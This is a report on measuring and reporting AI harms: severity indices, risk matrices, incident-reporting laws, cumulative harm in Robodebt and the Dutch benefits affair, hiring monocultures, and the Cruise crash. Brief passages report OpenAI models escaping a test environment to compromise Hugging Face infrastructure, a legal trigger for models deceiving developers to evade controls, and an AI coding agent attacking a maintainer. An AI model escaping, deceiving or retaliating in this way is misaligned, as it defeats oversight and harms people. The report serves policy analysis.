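To calculate AIH for a type of harm, the analyst numbers the severity levels from 1 to M and plots a point for each level. The horizontal axis shows the share of incidents at or below that level, and the vertical axis shows the level's number divided by M. AIH is the area under the line that joins these points. It is larger when more of the incidents are at high levels.

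The area works out as

AIH = (average level − ½) / M

Averaging severity levels treats them as evenly spaced. AIH therefore gives the same ranking as weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so makes the assumption it was designed to avoid. For example, five negligible incidents and five catastrophic ones have the same AIH as ten substantial ones. Vei and colleagues point out that AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity measure that uses average ranks.

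AIH also depends on proportions instead of totals. On a five-level scale, a system whose only incident is severe has an AIH of 0.70. If it also causes 20 minor incidents, its AIH falls to 0.32, although it has done more harm. This makes AIH unsuitable for comparing two suppliers. Vei and colleagues designed it to help regulators decide which types of harm to address first.

Vei and colleagues tested their method on 816 annotations of incidents from the public AIAAIC repository. They ranked harms by the group affected, such as workers, users or investors, so a trivial harm and a grave one to the same group counted equally. Political and physical harms came out highest. They report that the results were stable when they changed the order of the groups or added errors to the annotations. This suggests that the results are robust to noise, but it doesn't address the spacing of the levels.

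*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extended the approach to several ratings at once. It used 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, which rates ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

The researchers' method builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. A Lorenz zonoid is a solid shape that does the same for several quantities together. For each type of harm, the researchers made a table of incident counts, with a row for each of the five severity levels and a column for each of the three kinds of rating. They used it to calculate two indices of how unevenly the incidents were spread across the severity levels.

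The table below compares the first of these indices with AIH for direct harm. The average levels follow from the AIH formula, with M = 6 because the data also included a rating of 0.

| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Average level, direct harm | Zonoid index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
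| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The two measures rank these five types in opposite orders. The researchers' second zonoid index ranks all ten types in the reverse order of direct AIH.

Environmental harm has the highest zonoid index because nearly every incident has the same rating for it, negligible. The index doesn't depend on which rating is the common one. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462 whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic, and the index for environmental harm is almost exactly that.

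Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean that a type of harm is more severe or affects more people. They still suggest that types of harm with high values may deserve a closer look when people plan how to reduce harm. A regulator who followed the index alone would start with the type of harm that these incidents caused least.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a score, and the organisation deals first with risks in the red or highest-scoring cells. The method is quick and doesn't require anyone to state how much weight likelihood and severity should get, but whoever assigns the colours or scores is still setting those weights.

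*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows mathematically that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose one likelihood band runs from 1 to 10 per cent a year and the next from 10 to 50 per cent, while the "substantial" severity band covers losses from $1 million to $100 million. A failure with an 11 per cent chance of costing $1.1 million then goes in a higher-rated cell than one with a 9 per cent chance of costing $90 million. The second failure's expected loss is $8.1 million a year, about 67 times the first's $121,000.

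Cox found that a typical risk matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The results were worst when the most severe risks were also the least likely, and a matrix could then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A buyer faces this situation when comparing frequent small errors with a rare disaster.

A matrix can still help people in a meeting sort a long list of risks into those that need proper analysis and those that don't. Writing the estimated probability and loss in each cell, next to the colour, would let readers notice cases like the two above.

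### Reporting thresholds in law

A severity threshold is a level of harm that triggers an action even if only one incident reaches it. The assessor only has to decide whether an incident reaches that level, so they don't need to assign weights by deciding how many late payments are as bad as a death.

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly work this way.

| Law | What a company must report | Time limit | Position in early December 2026 |
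|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent cases | In force on paper, with little practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
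| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems are maximums. Under Article 73, a supplier must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

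The two-day limit covers disruption of critical infrastructure and also a "widespread infringement", such as the same breach of laws protecting individuals, committed by one operator in at least three member states. Both the gravity of a harm and its geographical spread can therefore shorten the deadline.

The Act requires no report for incidents below the threshold. A supplier whose system made 10,000 harmful errors, none of them serious, would have nothing to report under this rule. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of its draft guidance, notes that the Act doesn't define an ordinary "incident".

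The deadlines alone don't make clear which of these duties apply now. In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amended *Article 113*, which sets the starting dates, does not postpone Article 73, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

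Suppliers of high-risk systems probably don't have to report incidents yet, though the wording leaves some doubt. Their duty to report can have little effect before the law classifies any systems as high-risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the delayed rules, though it was writing when the postponement was still a provisional agreement.

According to Orrick, the requirements will cover a listed system sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A benefits office using an older system may therefore have to wait until 2030 for these protections, unless it writes a reporting duty into its contract.

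The European Commission's guidance on what counts as serious also appears to be unfinished. In a notice of 26 September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025), the Commission invited comments on a draft until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has not been delayed. It covers the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The rule, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of these models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, together with possible corrective measures.

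A case from July 2026 shows how uncertain the reporting threshold can be. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

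### Where to draw the line

Gomez and colleagues criticise both the EU and the Californian thresholds, for nearly opposite reasons. The EU's wording is hard to test because, before a developer can recognise an "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights, someone has to list those obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each one and find signs of a breach in the developer's data.

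California's law is more precise but sets part of its threshold very high. An incident has to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that would fall below both figures despite affecting 10,000 users and causing documented psychological harm.

They prefer the approach of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures in finance. DORA sets several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in costs. Using several thresholds reduces the chance that a serious incident is missed because it is modest on one dimension.

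Most of these laws also wait for harm to occur. In California, the theft of a model's parameters is reportable only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death or injury. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer in order to evade controls. Gomez and colleagues think an earlier trigger is justified when three conditions hold:

- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does
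- no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm that follows

They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

In their own framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response, an assessor works through eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
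3. Did the AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's parameters, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

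If the answer to the third question is yes, the assessor escalates the incident immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The assessor also escalates harm at level 4 or above if it is spreading across borders. Other incidents lead to an alert if they reveal a wider danger, and the assessor discards the rest.

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts, one of them for an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. They discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

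The Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets was also discarded at the second question, before anyone considered how many people had died. A threshold can therefore miss the most serious harms if an earlier question excludes them.

The fourth question concerns harms that are individually small. At the peak of the Grok deepfakes, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, most of which would have fallen below level 4 on their own. The assessors could rate them together because they grouped them by cause. DORA requires the same grouping for related failures in finance, but California's law has no such provision.

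Some harms continue all the time, so they either always exceed a fixed threshold or never reach it. Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on change for these harms. Banks already do this with fraud, tolerating a certain level of losses and escalating when losses exceed it. An AI developer would first need agreed categories of harm and enough data to establish a normal level, and neither exists yet for most harms.

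The ten cases are a useful check on whether the questions can be answered, but a limited test of whether the answers are right, because the same team wrote the questions, chose the incidents and judged the results. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

### Choosing a method and testing its weights

A threshold is appropriate when a single event should require action, such as stopping a system, notifying a regulator or opening an investigation. Minimum standards in purchasing are also thresholds. But when an incident is close to the threshold, a small rating error can change the outcome. Singh suggests rating the confidence of each decision as high, medium or low, and requiring a person to review those with low confidence.

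A ranking is enough to decide what to deal with first. An office with one engineer needs to know which fault to fix next, but not whether that fault is three or thirty times as bad as the one after it. The office does need to know this when deciding whether to hire a second engineer.

Totals suit harms that are similar enough to trade off against each other. For example, an office can total its payment errors each month, weighting each error by the clerks' time it takes up and the penalties it causes claimants. Totals are least suitable for combining injuries with privacy breaches. Separate totals for each type of harm would leave the person making the decision to compare them.

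Anyone who publishes a total should also report how much it depends on the weights. Suppose two suppliers' systems had the same amount of use. Supplier C's had 40 negligible, 20 minor and 2 substantial incidents, and Supplier D's had 10 negligible, 6 minor, 1 substantial and 1 severe.

| Weights for levels 1 to 4 | Supplier C | Supplier D |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 86 | 29 |
| 1, 3, 10, 50 | 120 | 88 |
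| 1, 5, 25, 125 | 190 | 190 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 440 | 1,170 |

If each level weighs the same multiple of the one below, the ranking switches when that multiple is five. A buyer can judge whether each level is more or less than five times as bad as the one below, but can't work out that threshold from the totals of 120 and 88 alone. Supplier D has an obvious reason to publish only those totals. Publishing the number of incidents at each level lets anyone repeat the calculation with different weights.

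The ratings need the same test, because steep weights make a total depend heavily on single incidents. If a second assessor rated D's worst incident as substantial instead of severe, D's total in the last row would fall from 1,170 to 270, and D would again look better than C.

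## Downstream and cumulative harm

Before rating an incident, an assessor has to decide which losses belong to it. Some are downstream harms, which follow from the incident's first effect, as when a benefits office wrongly stops a payment and a family loses its home. Others are cumulative harms, which build up from many events that may each be small. An organisation can easily miss both, because its records don't show the later losses and the small ones seem unimportant when staff look at them separately.

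### From a wrong output to a later loss

Suppose a benefits office's system wrongly calculates that a claimant owes $1,500. The office demands the money and deducts it from her benefits. She misses her rent, and her landlord evicts her. Someone assessing the harm needs different evidence for each step.

| Step | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The system calculated a debt of $1,500 | The data it used, the software version and a correct calculation |
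| Decision | The office demanded the money | A log of who or what approved the demand, and whether the office would have sent it without the system |
| Immediate loss | The office deducted $1,500 | Payment records, including any refund and its date |
| Later loss | The claimant lost her home | Her rent account, the dates, and how often similar people lose their homes without such a demand |

The supplier and the office should have most of the evidence for the first three steps. The last step is the hardest to prove in one person's case, because she might have fallen behind on her rent anyway.

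Downstream harm is easier to prove for a group than for one person. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that wrongly charges 2,000 claimants, and 60 of them lose their homes within a year. If 2 per cent of similar claimants lose their homes in a normal year, we would expect 40 to do so, and chance would typically shift that number by only about six. The charges therefore probably caused about 20 people to lose their homes, although nobody can say which 20. But this estimate works only if the two groups are alike. If the system mostly makes mistakes about people with irregular earnings, those people may already have had a higher risk of losing their homes.

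Showing that a loss would not have happened without the error doesn't settle who is responsible. If a car hits the claimant on her way to complain to the office, few people would blame the office for the crash, even though she was on that road because of the error. People would still blame the office for her eviction, because anyone who takes $1,500 from a person living on benefits can expect her to miss her rent. The landlord's part in the eviction doesn't change that. The supplier is responsible for the wrong calculation, and the office for acting on it without checking it.

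An assessor can reasonably stop counting downstream losses where the error no longer made a substantial difference, or where the organisation could not have expected that kind of loss. They can list more doubtful losses separately and say how strong the evidence is for each.

### When one record covers thousands of people

A hypothetical billing system makes 2 million decisions a year and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong. Each error wrongly charges a different customer $1,500, so 2,000 people lose $3 million in total. The supplier can truthfully advertise 99.9 per cent accuracy, and its staff may log only one incident because a single fault caused all the errors.

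*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes several kinds that are hard to count. Some have no clear beginning or end. Others happen repeatedly, as when a chatbot rarely invents facts but misleads thousands of people because it has millions of users. Others harm society without clearly harming any individual, as when a recommendation system allegedly showed claims of election fraud mostly to viewers who already doubted the result.

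To record repeated harm, the editors proposed the "variant", an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already in the database. Grouping variants keeps a database manageable, but the incident count then measures distinct patterns of failure instead of harmful events. Grouping also varies. Separate crashes involving the same car model can have separate entries, while the Dutch benefits affair, which harmed thousands of families, has only one, incident 101. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording that affair as one event and recording the harm to each family as a separate incident.

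An engineer counting faults to repair should count the billing error once, but a buyer measuring harm needs to count every customer affected. The choice also affects any severity-weighted total. On the five-level scale from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, a loss of $1,500 is negligible, but 2,000 such losses add up to $3 million, which is substantial. With the weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 that Abraham and colleagues used, 2,000 negligible incidents add 2,000 points to the supplier's total, while one substantial incident adds 10. Two suppliers with identical faults could therefore have scores that differ by a factor of 200 if their incidents are counted differently.

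The total loss doesn't show how much each person lost. A $1.50 overcharge to 2 million people adds up to $3 million, but it is unlikely to cost anyone a home. Small losses can still be serious when they keep falling on the same person. An error that costs someone $30 a week adds up to $1,500 in 50 weeks, but a log that treats each week separately records 50 negligible incidents.

In cases like these, the remedy is to count more carefully. For each fault, the organisation could record the number of wrong decisions, the number of people harmed, the total loss and the largest loss to any one person. Dismissing the weekly errors because each was minor would be the same mistake as looking only at the number of incidents.

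### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. According to Dutch News (2023), minor paperwork errors, such as sending a document late, led officials to wrongly assume that thousands of families were committing fraud. These parents had to pay back the allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, and could not apply for debt relief.

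Machine learning was one of several causes of the affair. The Tax Authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers, so a family could come under suspicion without a high score. Officials themselves stopped payments and demanded the money back, applying a very strict reading of the law. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly when the algorithmic parts were introduced. An assessor can say that the model contributed, but can't attribute every family's losses to it.

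The harm went on for years before journalists exposed it in 2018. The Dutch government later searched data going back to 2005 to find affected parents whose children had gone into care, according to its *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023).

One reason for the delay is that an office trying to catch fraud records a false accusation as a success. The courts did not correct the mistake either. The Dutch House of Representatives' first inquiry, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), criticised administrative judges for upholding the strict approach for years. Its second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), examined more broadly how the government fought fraud and how this affected citizens.

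Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that the authorities had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters. Some lost their jobs, marriages, health or homes, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state later compensated many more people, with a standard payment of at least €30,000.

The number of payments may be a poor measure of the number of victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos. The sources say that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims. If they are right, counting payments would overstate the number of families harmed, while relying on the early figure of 10,000 might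 miss many of them.

Money could not repair some of the losses, such as the years that parents and children spent apart. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple still fighting to bring their children home from foster care. The affair may have caused only some of such placements. To establish how many it caused, an assessor would have to compare the accused families with similar ones that faced no accusation, as with the evictions above.

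### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with much simpler software. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures come from Justice Beach's 2026 judgment approving the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The total depends on who counts as a victim, since some people proved that they owed nothing, but only after a long and stressful search for old payslips.

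A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the report's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the income that recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year.

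Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claimed benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work, so the software calculates that the government overpaid her. Australian law based entitlement on her actual income in each fortnight, so averaging alone could not prove a debt.

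The scheme became more automated over time. In the 2015 pilot, staff handled cases by hand but already relied on the tax data when recipients didn't reply. After the full online launch in September 2016, the software could match the data, calculate a debt and start recovery with little or no human involvement. Clarke finds in a case study that the scheme automated the inference, the decision and the action. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

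Robodebt did not use machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) calls the algorithm comparatively simple and its harms entirely predictable. Robodebt would not be an AI incident under a narrow definition of AI, but it is still relevant to buyers of AI systems because a false debt has the same effect on a person whether a learned model or a fixed rule produced it.

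Automation made the scale possible. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, but the online system sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the system, had debts based on averaging.

The harm was publicly known almost from the start. In December 2016 and January 2017, the press reported demonstrably wrong debts and the suicide of a young man. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

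The scheme continued partly because the department treated each successful challenge as an isolated case. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts, did not appeal and kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. Outside lawyers advised in a draft opinion in August 2018 that it was not lawful, but the government never had the opinion finalised.

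The department's files showed a series of corrected mistakes, but grouping the tribunal's rulings by cause would have shown one fault recurring. Better records would probably not have been enough, since the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It recommended, among other things, publishing significant tribunal decisions of this kind, opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

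The government refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A first court settlement distributed another A$112 million in 2022. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share a further A$475 million from the June 2026 settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028. A person who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for an individually assessed payment.

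The new settlement shows one way to limit responsibility for later losses. It covers economic loss only if the loss was foreseeable, and caps compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness at A$50,000. People close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the false debt "materially contributed" to the death, even if it wasn't the only cause. The two sides negotiated these limits, which don't measure the full harm. Beach said "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

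The two countries made different compromises. A standard payment is simpler to administer but may go to people who suffered little or no loss. Individual assessment can match the payment to the loss, but it takes years and requires evidence that some people no longer have.

### When organisations share a model

In both cases, a single government ran the system. A supplier that sells the same AI model to many organisations can cause a similar pattern without any of them noticing. The model may fail for all of them at once, and it may also reject the same person wherever she applies.

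Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, each applicant gets one wrong rejection on average and almost certainly gets past most of the employers. If all ten employers use the same model and it scores each applicant the same way every time, they all wrongly reject the same 1,000 people. The total number of errors and each employer's error rate are the same in both cases, so only someone who tracks applicants across employers would see the difference.

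*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used screening models from the supplier pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then recommended them or not. Some employers used the same model, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect nearly a year of applications.

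Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average and found that, for every number of applications, total rejection was more common than it would have been if the decisions were independent.

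That comparison may exaggerate the effect of sharing a supplier. People who keep applying may do so because earlier applications failed, so those with ten applications are not a random group. Bommasani and colleagues avoided this problem in a simulation, in which pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 models. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers included only models for positions the applicant might plausibly have applied to, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

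Real differences between applicants could still explain part of this, since a weak candidate might fail everywhere even if every employer used a different method. As a check, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that those rejections did look independent. But that experiment made its applications about equally appealing apart from traits such as race and age, so it can't show how often different employers would all reject the same weak candidate. The researchers also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so their study doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

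The same data show how totals can hide harm to a group. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold for scrutiny in American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately and found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8, by a statistically significant margin, in 10.6 per cent of positions. About a quarter of the applications from Black applicants were for those positions.

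Researchers disagree about how much it matters when decision-makers share a model. Earlier theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), found that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives, because everyone then makes the same mistakes. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that using one algorithm raises the risk that a person faces exclusion everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a study of matching markets, which found that a shared algorithm could help applicants find suitable places but made outcomes more variable for those most at risk.

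Whether similar AI decisions add up to greater harm also depends on the setting. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose hauliers for shippers. Agents that used the same models made very similar choices on the first day, but how long the similarity lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. A haulier that everyone chooses will fill up or raise its prices, which pushes some customers elsewhere. A rejected job applicant has no such protection, because the next employer's model doesn't account for how many others have already rejected her.

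### Counting each loss once

An assessor who follows harm this far can easily count the same money several times. Suppose the claimant who wrongly lost $1,500 then couldn't pay her $1,200 rent. Her landlord charged a $50 late fee, and she borrowed $1,200 for the rent and paid $180 in interest. Adding up every figure gives $4,130. But she owed the rent anyway, and the loan only replaced money the office had taken. Her actual loss is the $1,500, the fee and the interest, or $1,730. If the office refunds the $1,500, she is still $230 worse off.

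The safest method is to compare each party's position after the incident with what it would have been otherwise. The assessor should also note who bears each loss. A refund moves the $1,500 loss from the claimant to the office, so a total that includes both her original loss and the refund counts it twice. The office's costs for lawyers and extra staff are new losses and belong in the total, as does any business it lost because people stopped trusting it.

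Official figures can lead to the same mistake. The Royal Commission's overview says the Australian government reimbursed A$746 million and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Adding these gives about A$2.5 billion, far more than the A$1.763 billion the government had demanded, because the larger figure appears to include debts people had already paid. The 2026 settlement guards against double payment by excluding money the government has already repaid and by placing anyone who fits several categories of claimant only in the one that pays the most.

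When organisations share a model, they can count the same harm more than once, and none of them can correct this from its own records alone. If five employers wrongly reject the same applicant and she spends a year out of work, each might record a loss of $40,000 in wages. Together they would report $200,000, although she could have held only one of the jobs. The total should count her lost year once, even though all five rejections count towards the error rate.

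## Reputational damage after an AI incident

An AI incident can make people lose trust in an organisation even if it never harmed them. If a benefits office uses software that wrongly accuses several hundred families of fraud, other claimants may start to doubt every letter the office sends them, and other cities may cancel their orders for the software. If these reactions last, they can cost more than the compensation the office owes the families. One such incident can damage trust more than hundreds of small errors, which may barely affect it.

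### Why one event can change trust

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people treat some accidents as signals about risks they can't see. A train crash that kills many people may have little effect beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already understand trains and how they fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have far larger effects if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and stronger public opposition to nuclear power.

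Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why such a reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a claimant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the benefits office's system has a serious hidden fault. A system with the fault produces a wave of false accusations in 10 per cent of years, and a system without it does so in 0.01 per cent. If a wave occurs this year, then

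odds of a hidden fault = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.10 / 0.0001) ≈ 53 to 1

and the claimant should now think the fault is about 98 per cent likely. The office's 300 late payments would leave the probability at 5 per cent if a system makes them equally often with and without the fault. If the fault also made late payments more common, their number would be informative too. Familiarity matters for a similar reason, since people who already know how often trains crash learn little from one more crash.

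Most people hear about an incident secondhand. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) describes how journalists, officials, campaigners and friends select and interpret the information they pass on, which can make a risk seem larger or smaller. People then avoid a product, sue or demand new rules, which causes further losses, sometimes to firms that had nothing to do with the event. The framework is useful for tracing how a loss spread, but it can't predict which incident will become notorious, because it allows a risk to be either amplified or played down and so fits almost any outcome.

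*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of amplification in a simulated market for AI models. In the simulation, negative coverage of a supplier makes more of its users consider alternatives, but doesn't directly change how satisfied they are. The researchers assumed this effect, so it isn't evidence of how real customers behave.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

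In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model and a person's judgement for forecasting outcomes such as business students' performance. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster.

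The participants saw a series of ordinary mistakes and no disaster, so the result suggests that frequent small errors can also damage trust if users notice them. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A benefits office might therefore keep its clerks' trust in the system by letting them correct it, though this would protect claimants only if the corrections were good.

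In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 experiments on whether distrust spreads from one system to another. The 3,724 participants read about mistakes in public services, such as the allocation of disability benefits. They were more inclined to generalize from one AI system's mistake to other AI systems than from one official's mistake to other officials. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are. People may be right about this when two offices use the same underlying model.

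These experiments measured choices and expectations shortly after people learned of the errors, and people can behave differently in a real market. Driverless vehicles in the United States covered more than three times as many miles in 2025 as in 2024, by Mengesha and colleagues' estimates, even though one of the industry's best-known companies had recently failed after a notorious crash. The industry might have grown faster without that crash, but distrust of one company didn't stop people from using the others.

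### The end of Cruise's robotaxi business

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car couldn't avoid hitting her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side-on collision, and instead of making an emergency stop, the car pulled forward about 20 feet and dragged her. She suffered serious injuries.

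This account comes from a statement Cruise published in January 2024 with the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate. An engineering firm that Cruise had also hired to examine the car's behaviour identified the misclassified impact as the main cause of the dragging. The software had also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was trying to pull over.

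The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One of its reasons was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Cruise responded that its staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but nobody mentioned it aloud in those meetings. The staff meant to let the "video speak for itself", but internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings. Cruise also never corrected its first press statement, issued before its employees learned of the dragging. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports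 that their car, not the human driver, had caused the accident.

The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators in those briefings. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so outsiders had reason to be cautious about that conclusion. By then, the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission doesn't contradict the law firm's conclusion about the oral briefings, but Cruise admitted to more than failing to point something out in a video.

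In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Someone assessing the reputational damage has to decide how much of this loss came from the crash, how much from the way Cruise handled it, and how much would have happened anyway.

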